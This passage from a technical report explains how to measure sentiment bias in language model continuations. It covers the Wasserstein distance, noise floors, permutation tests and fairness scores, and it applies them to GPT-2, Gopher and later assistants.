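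According to the same paper, an average gap of 3% of the scale is equivalent to taking one star off 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority group, or lowering three of every 100 such reviews from five stars to one.

In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences through newer scoring tools. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier scored sentences about women roughly 0.04 higher than those about men, and sentences with European-American names roughly 0.03 higher than those with African-American names. Both gaps were about 0.02 with a regard classifier. A toxicity classifier, which estimates how offensive a text is, showed no reliable gap.

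Zhang and colleagues call the bias moderate for sentiment, weak for regard and absent for toxicity. "Moderate" seems too strong, because the sentiment gaps are only 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, and statisticians usually call even 0.2 small. Whether a bias of 0.03 matters depends on the size of the gap being measured. It could explain only a small part of the distance of 0.13 between the baker and accountant texts, but it is about ten times the gap of 0.003 that Bouchard measured for GPT-4o mini.

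The toxicity result applies only to the names and family words in those sentences. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) found that when a sentence named certain marginalised groups, even positive sentiment towards them could make a classifier more likely to label it toxic. Garg and colleagues' classifier made a similar mistake when it rated "Some people are gay" as almost certainly toxic.

Sentiment word lists can also contain words that name the groups being compared. In CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs about social class, Zhang and colleagues found that VADER scored the more stereotypical sentence 0.43 lower than the other on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. They attribute this to the word "poor", which VADER's dictionary treats as negative. Huang and colleagues' argument for counting opinion words works for countries, names and occupations, but it would fail in a comparison of poor and rich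 people.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to leave the prompt out of the text that the classifier scores, as DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) did for Gopher. The prompt always contains the group word, so this removes one occurrence of that word from every text. It also removes any emotional wording in the template itself, such as the "good" in "[Name] is good at".

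However, models often repeat the group word. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the share of continuations that did so before any penalty ranged from 10% for occupations in the model trained on news to 54% for names in the model trained on Wikipedia. If a classifier subtracts 0.03 whenever a certain name appears, the false gap is still about 0.016 at a repetition rate of 54%, compared with 0.003 at 10%.

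Leaving out the prompt can also change the meaning. If a model completes "Jake is good at" with "nothing", the full sentence is an insult, but the continuation alone looks neutral.

Masking goes further by replacing the group words wherever they occur. Sheng and colleagues replaced them with "XYZ" before showing texts to human raters, so that the raters' views of the group would not affect their labels. A researcher could do the same for a classifier, but other clues to the group usually remain. In Sheng and colleagues' example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", "her" still indicates a woman, and a text about Chile may mention Santiago.

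In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people of different races and genders, then removed the pronouns and every explicit mention of race or gender. A simple classifier could still pick out the texts about a given group, with an average accuracy of 96% for GPT-4. That figure somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because it only had to decide whether a text belonged to one particular group, and answering "no" every time would already score well. Still, if the remaining words reveal the group, they can also affect a sentiment classifier's scores.

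Masking can also hide real hostility. For example, it turns "That's so gay" into "That's so XYZ", which no longer reads as an insult.

Huang and colleagues used several classifiers, which protects against errors peculiar to any one of them but offers less protection against biases they share. Shared biases are common. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, for example, most of the systems that rated positivity gave higher scores to sentences with European-American names. Agreement between Google's service and BERT is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and the word count.

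A researcher can check the classifier more directly by taking the generated continuations about Jamal, changing the name to Jake throughout, and scoring both versions. Only the name differs, so any difference in score comes from how the classifier scores the name. This test is easy to run, but it doesn't detect errors caused by the subject matter.

Researchers can use human ratings to catch errors of both kinds, but they would need far more ratings than Huang and colleagues collected. Their correlations pool all the texts, so they can't be used to tell whether a classifier scores texts about one group too low compared with another. If a classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a researcher would need about 1,600 rated texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 in average error between two groups. The raters might also be biased, which is why Sheng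 and colleagues masked the group words.

Current language models can also act as judges and follow detailed instructions, such as to rate how a text treats a person instead of its overall tone. But a judge has probably learned from much the same writing as the model under test and may share its associations. *Scaling Language Models* points out that a model needs to be familiar with toxic text to classify it accurately, and reports that generating toxic language and recognising it were correlated across the Gopher models. A good judge may therefore still be biased, so it needs the same tests with matched sentences as any other classifier.

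### Sentiment and regard

Even a perfect sentiment classifier can misjudge regard, which is how favorably a text portrays a person. Sheng and colleagues give two examples. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

Sheng and colleagues had three people label 360 generated texts for both sentiment and regard to find out how often the two measures disagree. They kept the 302 texts with a clear majority label of positive, neutral or negative. The rank correlation between sentiment and regard was 0.95 for texts about a person's reputation, but only 0.70 for texts about work, because people describe most jobs in neutral words even when the job carries a stigma. Sentiment is therefore a good substitute for regard after an opening such as "[Name] is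 known for", but a poorer one in texts about someone's job.

Scoring sentiment with an automatic tool adds errors. VADER's sentiment scores correlated with the human regard labels at 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for work.

Regard is usually closer to what researchers want to know, but it is harder to measure automatically. Sheng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier for regard on only 212 texts. It correctly classified just under 80% of the 30 test texts, but with so small a sample the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

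The weaker bias that Zhang and colleagues found in a regard classifier may partly reflect a lack of sensitivity. When they applied a regard classifier to RedditBias, a collection of Reddit comments that includes many hateful remarks about minorities, its average scores for minority and majority groups differed by less than 0.02. The sentiment and toxicity scores differed more. Zhang and colleagues note that this stability may mean the classifier misses harmful nuances. A classifier that gave every text the same score would show no bias, but it also couldn't detect bias in a language model.

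### Flattering stereotypes

Some stereotypes are favourable in both sentiment and regard. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 described a Black woman with "unspoken strength and resilience", an Asian woman whose "petite frame is both elegant and unassuming", and a white man whose pale skin sometimes reddens in the sun. A sentiment classifier would probably score the women's descriptions at least as high as the man's, even though the praise fits stereotypes of the Black woman who can endure anything and the Asian woman who draws no attention to herself.

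Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' texts with self-descriptions that people had written in response to the same prompt. The models' texts contained more words overall from a published list of stereotypes about Black people, but only words that weren't negative, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never words such as "violent", "lazy" and "criminal".

If two groups receive equally flattering stereotypes, the distance between their sentiment distributions can be close to zero. The distance rises when one group's stereotypes are more flattering, but a penalty that closes the gap may only make the stereotypes equally flattering without removing them.

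Cheng and colleagues compare word frequencies instead of scoring sentiment. Their method finds the words that appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about white people or men, whom they treat as the unmarked defaults. This can reveal stereotypes that nobody thought to list in advance, though a person still has to decide which words are harmful.

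## The Wasserstein distance between two sentiment distributions

The Wasserstein-1 distance between two lists of sentiment scores is the smallest average distance the scores in one list must move to match the other list. The mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781 in terms of moving soil, and computer scientists call this measure the earth mover's distance.

### The least cost of moving the scores

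Suppose four texts about group A score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four texts about group B score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. To turn A's list into B's, we pair each score in A with one in B and move it there. There are 24 possible pairings, and we measure each by the average distance the scores move. If we pair the scores in order, from lowest to highest, they move 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.125.

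No other pairing costs less. For example, a pairing that sends 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.4 spends 1.1 on those two moves, which cross each other. If we uncross them, so that 0.2 goes to 0.4 and 0.8 goes to 0.9, they cost only 0.3. Uncrossing two moves never makes them longer in total, so matching the sorted lists always gives the minimum. For two samples of equal size $n$, where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest scores in each, the distance is therefore

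$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

*On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples* (2025) derives the same formula from the general definition, which also covers samples of different sizes and continuous distributions. In the general case, a score's weight can split between several destinations. A plan $\pi$ specifies how much weight travels from each point $x$ to each point $y$, and the distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that starts with exactly $P$ and ends with exactly $Q$:

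$$W_1(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \int |x - y| \, d\pi(x, y)$$

We can also compute the distance as an area. Let $F(t)$ be the share of A's scores that are at or below $t$, and $G(t)$ the same share for B. These are the cumulative distributions, and for a finite sample each one looks like a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The distance is the area between them:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |F(t) - G(t)| \, dt$$

In the example, the two staircases are 0.25 apart from 0.2 to 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 0.8 to 0.9, and they coincide everywhere else. The area between them is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Matching sorted scores gives the same result because it adds up this area in horizontal slices, while the integral adds it up in vertical slices.

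### The average gap over all thresholds

The area formula connects the distance to demographic parity. Suppose an application treats a text as positive if its score is above some threshold $\tau$. Demographic parity requires the same share of texts to be positive for both groups. That share is $1 - F(\tau)$ for A and $1 - G(\tau)$ for B, so the gap between them is $|F(\tau) - G(\tau)|$. If nobody knows which threshold the application will use, we can average the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight:

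$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left|\Pr(S_A > \tau) - \Pr(S_B > \tau)\right| = \int_0^1 |F(\tau) - G(\tau)| \, d\tau = W_1$$

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues proved this identity in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) for classifiers that make decisions about people, and Huang and colleagues applied it to sentiment. Their distance of 0.13 between the baker and accountant texts means that, at a threshold picked at random, the shares of positive texts differ by 13 percentage points on average.

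The identity also follows from considering how moving a single text's score affects its label. Moving a score from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the label only if the threshold lies between those values, as a tenth of all thresholds do. The length of a move is therefore the probability that it changes the label when the threshold is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest share of texts, averaged over thresholds, whose labels would have to change to make the groups equal.

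Looking at only one threshold can be misleading. At 0.55, half of the texts in each group of the example are positive, so demographic parity holds. At 0.65, a quarter of A's texts and half of B's are positive. Jiang and colleagues found the same problem in real data on bank customers divided into five age groups. One existing method shifts each group's scores to equalise the positive rates at a threshold of 0.5. It reduced the gap at that threshold, summed over the groups, from 0.135 to 0.018. But the average gap over all thresholds, summed over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.06.

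If the distance is zero, the two cumulative distributions must coincide, because an average of non-negative gaps is zero only if every gap is zero. (Strictly, an integral ignores isolated points, but two cumulative distributions can't differ at an isolated point alone.) The positive rates are then equal at every threshold, which is strong demographic parity. Conversely, strong demographic parity makes the two distributions identical, so their distance is zero.

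A small distance does not guarantee a small gap at every threshold. If every text about A scores 0.49 and every text about B scores 0.51, the distance is only 0.02, but an application that publishes only texts scoring above 0.5 would publish every text about B and none about A. If the distance is $W$, the gap can exceed a size $g$ at no more than a share $W/g$ of the thresholds. With a distance of 0.13, the gap could still exceed 50 percentage points at up to 26% of thresholds. Huang and colleagues' requirement that the distance stay below $\epsilon$ therefore limits only the average gap across thresholds. A company that knows which threshold it will use should also check the gap there.

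### Comparison with other measures

Other measures can rank the same pairs of distributions differently. The table shows six of them for the example above and for three simpler pairs.

| Measure | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, 0.5 | All 0.49 and all 0.51 | All 0 and all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Difference in means | 0.125 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
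| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon (base 2) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The difference in means is the simplest alternative, but it misses differences that cancel out. If one group's texts score 0.1 and 0.9 and the other's both score 0.5, both groups average 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) shows that the difference in means never exceeds the Wasserstein distance. The two are equal when every move goes in the same direction, as in the four-text example.

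*A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) illustrates that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, whereas the Wasserstein distance is the area between them. For fairness, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the difference in positive rates at the threshold where that difference is largest. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) defines strong demographic parity using either measure. The definitions are equivalent because both measures are zero only when the distributions are identical. When the distributions are not identical, the measures can differ greatly. If every score is 0.49 in one group and 0.51 in the other, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 1, which is a useful warning if an application's threshold might fall between those scores. But the statistic is also 1 if the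 scores are 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the difference in tone is trivial or the largest possible.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of scores. Kullback-Leibler divergence is $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of score $k$. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if the first distribution includes a score that the second lacks. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture.

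All three measures ignore how far apart the scores are. Sentiment scores with several decimal places rarely coincide exactly, so two raw samples have little or no overlap and these measures are near their maximum. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to use the Wasserstein distance, which works even for distributions with no score in common. A researcher could group the scores into bins first, but the result then depends on where the bins begin and end. If two bins meet at 0.5, the measures treat a score of 0.51 as identical to 0.99 but completely different from 0.49.

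These measures are better suited to answers with no natural order, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used them to test whether small edits to a prompt change a model's probabilities for each option. In their simulations, Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergence detected far more of the true effects than counting how often the chosen answer changed. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, so the count misses the shift. Sorting texts into positive and negative before comparing two groups loses information in the same way.

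### Direction and scale

The Wasserstein distance is the same whichever group gets the more positive texts, so the figure of 0.13 alone doesn't show that GPT-2 favoured bakers. Becker and colleagues therefore split the distance into the part from thresholds at which A has the lower positive rate and the part from thresholds at which B does. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar split. In the four-text example, all of the 0.125 comes from thresholds at which A has the lower rate. When one group scores 0.1 and 0.9 and the other scores 0.5 and 0.5, the distance of 0.4 splits into 0.2 in each direction. The difference between the two parts is the difference in means, so readers can recover both parts if the difference in means is reported alongside the distance.

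The distance also depends on the classifier's scale. If Huang and colleagues had left Google's ratings on their original scale, every distance would be twice as large. The effect is harder to spot when a classifier stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Suppose one classifier gives every text about A a score of 0.45 and every text about B a score of 0.55, while another gives the same texts 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the texts in the same order, but the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.8. If a classifier pushes every score all the way to 0 or 1, the distance becomes the difference between the two groups' shares of positive texts, and comparing whole distributions no longer has an advantage.

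Becker and colleagues, who work for a German credit bureau, warn that a company could hide bias by stretching the parts of the scale where two groups differ little and shrinking the parts where they differ a lot. This would leave the ranking of individuals unchanged. They propose replacing each score with its rank among all the scores before computing the distance, because rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change the ranks.

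Ranks ignore how far apart two scores are. If one group scores 0.49 and the other 0.51, the rank-based distance is 0.5, the maximum for two groups of equal size. It is also 0.5 if the groups score 0 and 1. The size of a difference in tone matters to people reading the text, so it would be a mistake to use ranks alone. But raw scores have a limitation too, since a step from 0.5 to 0.6 may not be the same change in tone as a step from 0.8 to 0.9. It makes sense to report both distances and to be wary of any finding that appears in only one.

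### The sampling noise floor

Two samples from the same prompt differ by chance, so the distance between them is above zero. The sampling noise floor is the expected distance between two samples from the same distribution.

For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, it is possible to work this out. Draw two independent samples of $n$ scores each. The share of scores at or below $t$ has a variance of $t(1-t)/n$ in each sample, so the difference between the two shares has a variance of $2t(1-t)/n$. For large $n$ the difference is approximately normal with a mean of zero, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Integrating over $t$ gives the expected area between the staircases:

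$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \int_0^1 \sqrt{t(1-t)} \, dt = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{8} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx 0.313\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The floor is about 0.063 for 50 texts per group, 0.044 for 100, and 0.014 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many texts.

The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, not just the uniform one. Cohen, Tegnér and Wiesel (2019), in *Bounding quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure*, use a limit theorem showing that the distance between a sample and its source, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. A theorem by Fournier and Guillin, restated in *A note on $L^1$-Convergence of the Empiric Minimizer for unbounded functions* (2023), gives the same rate for one-dimensional data that aren't too prone to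 extreme values. Without such a condition, convergence can be arbitrarily slow (*Feature Selection via Maximizing Distances between Class Conditional Distributions*, 2024), but this can't happen with scores between 0 and 1.

The constant 0.313 depends on the shape of the distribution. For another distribution, $F(t)(1-F(t))$ replaces $t(1-t)$ in the integral. If half the scores are 0 and half are 1, the constant rises to its maximum of 0.399, and the floor at 1,000 texts is 0.018. If the scores are uniform but cover only a fifth of the scale, the floor falls to a fifth of its value, or about 0.003. Cohen and colleagues prove that the most extreme chance distances are largest when nearly all the scores are at 0 and 1, so a calculation for that case gives a safe limit for any classifier.

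The distance of 0.13 between the baker and accountant texts, with 1,000 samples each, is about nine times the floor for uniform scores. Bouchard measured a distance of 0.003 for GPT-4o mini. The floor for uniform scores would fall to that level only with about 22,000 texts per group, or about 900 if the scores covered a fifth of the scale. A very small distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the number of texts and the spread of their scores.

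The floor also limits how strict a fairness requirement can be. With uniform scores and 1,000 texts per group, a perfectly fair model would fail a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$ more often than not. A model tested with 100 texts per prompt also shouldn't be compared directly with one tested with 1,000, because chance adds more to the first model's distances. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the floor, since each distance in the average has its own floor.

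Subtracting the floor from a measured distance doesn't solve the problem. When the true gap is much larger than the noise at most thresholds, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the distance is nearly unbiased. Subtracting 0.014 from 0.13 would therefore overcorrect.

### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test estimates the noise from the data, without assuming that the scores are uniform. If the group makes no difference, it doesn't matter which texts came from which prompt, and shuffling the labels should produce distances like the one observed. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set out the procedure for comparing a model's answers to two prompts. Applied to sentiment, it has four steps:

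1. Compute the distance between the two sets of $n$ scores.
2. Put all $2n$ scores together, divide them at random into two sets of $n$, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the second step $B$ times, and count the repetitions in which the distance is at least as large as the original one.
4. Compute the p-value as $(1 + \text{count})/(1 + B)$.

The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if the group made no difference. The test requires no further sampling from the model because it reuses the existing texts.

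In the four-text example, the eight scores can be divided into two sets of four in 70 ways, and every division gives a distance of at least 0.125, the observed distance. The p-value is therefore 1, and the data contain no evidence of a difference between the groups. A distance of almost the same size between the baker and accountant texts is strong evidence of a difference, because with 1,000 texts in each group, shuffling the scores would typically give a distance of only about 0.014.

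Rauba and colleagues applied the test to the meaning of answers instead of their sentiment. They told the model to act as, for example, a doctor or a comedian before asking it a medical question, and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the answers shifted. For GPT-4, the four medical roles produced divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them statistically significant, while the comedian role produced a significant divergence of 0.32. Without the significance test, the 0.22 for "doctor" could have been mistaken for a real effect.

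The same shuffling works for other measures. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes it for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and notes that it is valid for small samples and for non-continuous distributions. The latter is useful for sentiment, because a word count gives exactly 0.5 to every text with no opinion words. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) proposes a variant of the Wasserstein test whose null distribution doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

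Running many tests produces false alarms. Huang and colleagues' 45 pairs of countries and ten templates make 450 comparisons, so at the usual 5% level, about 22 would be significant even if the model were perfectly fair. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.00011, which is impossible with fewer than about 9,000 shuffles. Holm's correction gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. The smallest p-value must still pass the Bonferroni threshold, but the threshold loosens for each larger p-value. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used Holm's correction for 320 comparisons of puzzle answers, with 10,000 shuffles each. Total variation was a reasonable measure there because the distributions were over distinct answers.

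A bootstrap interval shows how precisely the researcher has measured the distance, which a p-value doesn't. The researcher draws $n$ scores with replacement from each group's own sample, computes the distance, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval. If the scores in the baker and accountant texts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and nearly all the moves go in one direction, the interval around 0.13 would run from about 0.10 to 0.16.

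The bootstrap interval is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. Every resampled distance is positive, so the interval will almost never include zero, even for a fair model. The permutation test is the right tool for deciding whether a gap exists, and the bootstrap is for estimating the size of a clear gap.

The interval also depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling individual texts gives an interval for these particular prompts only. To generalise to other prompts, the researcher has to resample whole prompts, keeping all the texts from each one together. Yang and colleagues do this in their tests, drawing each original prompt along with all its edited versions.

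### When any change of wording has an effect

A significant result shows that the two prompts lead to different distributions, but not that the group caused the difference. Swapping the group also changes the wording, and with enough samples, almost any edit will produce a significant result in a permutation test. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, point out that a standard test can find a difference between two prompts that mean the same thing. They propose testing a prompt against a collection of equivalent prompts, but work out the details only for yes-or-no answers.

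Yang and colleagues used medical exam questions to demonstrate the problem. Changing the patient's gender made DeepSeek-R1 change its answer 14.9% of the time, but rewording a sentence did so 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They also tested two Llama models on 100 descriptions of patients, with three yes-or-no questions about care and four kinds of edit, including swapping or removing the patient's gender. In a permutation test, the effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Only two of those 14 had a larger effect than a paraphrase that aimed to change a similar share of the text. The paraphrase test was also more demanding in other respects, so the choice of baseline may not explain why all of the other twelve failed it.

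Their results also show that the noise floor can vary between models. On one of the three questions, the gender swap produced a divergence of about 0.02 in both Llama models, but it was significant only for the larger one, whose repeated answers to the same prompt varied less.

On the same question, 6% of the smaller model's answers changed when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% changed when it altered 60%. Because the size of the rewording matters, a swap of one name should be compared with an edit of one word. For names, a convenient baseline would be another name with the same associations. If the distance between "Jake" and "Scott" is as large as the distance between "Jake" and "Jamal", the second distance is poor evidence of racial bias.

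A paraphrase baseline can also be too strict. Paraphrases sometimes change the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and Yang and colleagues caution that failing to exceed the baseline doesn't prove that an effect is absent. More seriously, distances have no direction. Rewording may make texts more positive after some prompts and more negative after others, whereas bias may shift them consistently in one direction. In a set of 70 decisions about people, describing someone as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference from paraphrasing, but their tests on this set compared only the size of the changes.

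They did test for direction in another experiment, in which a model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. In a regression, though, changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A researcher could use the same approach for sentiment by testing whether the mean score shifts in the same direction from prompt to prompt, and report the result next to the Wasserstein distance.

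## Scores for whole models, from GPT-2 to current assistants

Testing one model produces hundreds of Wasserstein distances, 450 of them for countries alone. To compare whole models, Huang and colleagues condense these distances into an individual fairness score and a group fairness score. The two scores can lead to completely different conclusions about the same texts.

### How the two scores work

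The individual fairness score is the average distance between prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Let $P_a^m$ be the sentiment distribution for group $a$ after template $m$. With $M$ templates and $K$ groups, each template has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of groups, so

$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{2}{M K (K-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{a<b} W_1(P_a^m, P_b^m)$$

The group fairness score pools the texts before comparing them. Let $P_a$ be the distribution of scores for all texts about group $a$, whichever template they came from, and let $P_*$ be the distribution for all texts about all groups:

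$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{a} W_1(P_a, P_*)$$

For both scores, lower is fairer.

Suppose a model writes two texts about men and two about women for each of two templates, one about work and one about reputation. Its texts about women are harsher than its texts about men for the work template and warmer for the reputation template, the pattern Sheng and colleagues found in GPT-2.

| Template | Scores for men | Scores for women | Distance |
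|---|---|---|---|
| "worked as" | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "was known for" | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 |

The individual score is 0.2, the average of the two template distances. The group score is zero because the pooled scores for men and women are identical.

This model writes a harsher text when asked about a woman's job than when asked about a man's, and kind texts about other women's reputations don't make up for that. The individual score detects this difference, but the group score only measures whether the model's output as a whole is equally positive about both groups.

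Now suppose that the second template has the same scores as the first, so that both gaps run against women. The individual score is still 0.2, but the group score is only 0.1. It is half as large because it compares each group with a pool that includes the group itself. Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distributions of two groups of equal size. The pool's cumulative distribution is $(F+G)/2$, and

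$$\left|F - \frac{F+G}{2}\right| = \left|G - \frac{F+G}{2}\right| = \frac{|F-G|}{2}$$

Each group is therefore half as far from the pool as it is from the other group, and the group score is half the distance between them. (Groups of unequal size give the same result. The larger group is closer to the pool and the smaller one farther away, but the two distances still add up to the distance between the groups.)

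With $K$ groups of equal size, a similar argument gives an upper limit. The gap between one group's cumulative distribution and the pool's is the average of that group's gaps from all $K$ groups, including a gap of zero from itself. Averaging can cancel gaps but never enlarge them, and the same is true of pooling the templates, so

$$\text{G.F.} \le \frac{K-1}{K} \, \text{I.F.}$$

The group score can be at most 50% of the individual score for two groups, 90% for ten countries and 97% for 29 occupations. A model with an individual score of 0.10 for both gender and countries could therefore have group scores of 0.05 for gender and 0.09 for countries, so the lower group score doesn't show that the model is fairer about gender. If the group score is far below its limit, some of the gaps must have cancelled out, so it helps to publish both scores. Sampling noise also widens the difference between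 the scores, because each distance in Huang and colleagues' individual score for countries uses 1,000 texts per country, while each distance in the group score uses 10,000 texts about one country.

Both scores are averages, so they can hide a single badly treated group. Suppose a model writes identically about nine countries, but every text about a tenth scores 0.20 lower. Only nine of the 45 pairs include that country, so the individual score is just 0.04. The group score is 0.036. If one occupation out of 29 were the outlier, the individual score would be about 0.014, which chance alone could produce with 1,000 texts per prompt. A list of each group's average sentiment would reveal the outlier.

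### GPT-2

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-2's training data or training code, so Huang and colleagues could measure its bias but not retrain it with their penalties. They compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version with their own two baseline models, one with 257 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles and one with 708 million trained on news. GPT-2 had the worst individual and group scores of the three in most cases. The list of countries should, if anything, have favoured GPT-2, because Huang and colleagues had picked countries at the extremes of their own baseline's output.

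They suggest that GPT-2's training on web pages may be the reason. That is plausible, since Wikipedia's editors aim for a neutral tone and many web authors don't. But GPT-2 is also two to six times the size of the other models and has a somewhat different design, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

DeepMind's tests offer some indirect support for the training data as the cause, though they measured toxicity rather than sentiment. The researchers had three models of nearly the same size write texts without a prompt. The chance of at least one toxic text in a batch of 25 was 12% for a model trained on a cleaned-up collection of web pages, 19% for one trained on DeepMind's own mixture of sources, and 42% for GPT-2. Since the model with the lowest figure also learned from web pages, the problem may be too little filtering rather than the use of web pages, if the data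 is the cause.

### Gopher

In 2021, DeepMind researchers applied the group fairness score to six models in the Gopher family, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. They kept the countries and occupations that Huang and colleagues had used, added race and religion, and sampled 100 continuations of 50 tokens for each filled-in template.

| Attribute | Groups | Templates | Texts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
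| Country | 10 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Occupation | 29 | 31 | 89,900 |
| Race | 7 | 34 | 23,800 |
| Religion | 7 | 34 | 23,800 |

The seven groups for race and for religion include the version with no group word.

Sentiment bias showed no clear trend with model size, which suggests that models don't become fairer or more biased through size alone. The average sentiment of each group's texts also didn't depend strongly on size, although it fell slightly in the larger models for a few groups, such as "Atheist".

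The group averages are more informative than the summary score. "Atheist" had notably low sentiment among the religions, "White" and "Black" among the races, and "sheriff" and "guard" among the occupations. The countries fell into two clusters, and all the Middle Eastern ones were in the lower one, so Huang and colleagues' baseline isn't the only model with this divide.

Some of the low average scores probably reflect subject matter. Gopher used adjectives such as "dangerous" and "bad" disproportionately often for a sheriff compared with a baker, and adjectives such as "delicious" and "sweet" disproportionately often for the baker. The adjectives it used disproportionately often for "Atheist" compared with "Christian" included "intelligent" and "logical" as well as "wrong", which seems to reflect writing about arguments over belief more than simple contempt.

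Two features of the design could have lowered the scores. DeepMind's researchers reported only the group score, so opposite gaps in different templates may have cancelled out. They also used nucleus sampling, which at each step samples only from the most likely tokens, in this case those that together have 80% of the probability. This makes unusual continuations rarer, including unusually hostile ones. Huang and colleagues sampled from the model's full probability distribution, so the scores in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

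A much larger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), did find that bias increased with model size, though it decreased with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. The audit used entity names as probes in controlled texts and collected 1.9 billion data points across several tasks, languages and models. Prompting in Chinese or Russian didn't remove the models' preferences for the Western-aligned side.

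The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Elbouanani and colleagues measured disparities across a range of tasks rather than the sentiment of free continuations, and they had so much data that they could detect trends too small for DeepMind's test. The Gopher models also had no instruction tuning. Today's assistants are larger and instruction-tuned, and these findings suggest that size and instruction tuning push their bias in opposite directions.

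### GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5

The most detailed sentiment scores for assistants come from Bouchard, who tested two OpenAI and three Google models with five sets of prompts. Each model wrote about 25,000 responses to each set. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are well behind the assistants of late 2026.

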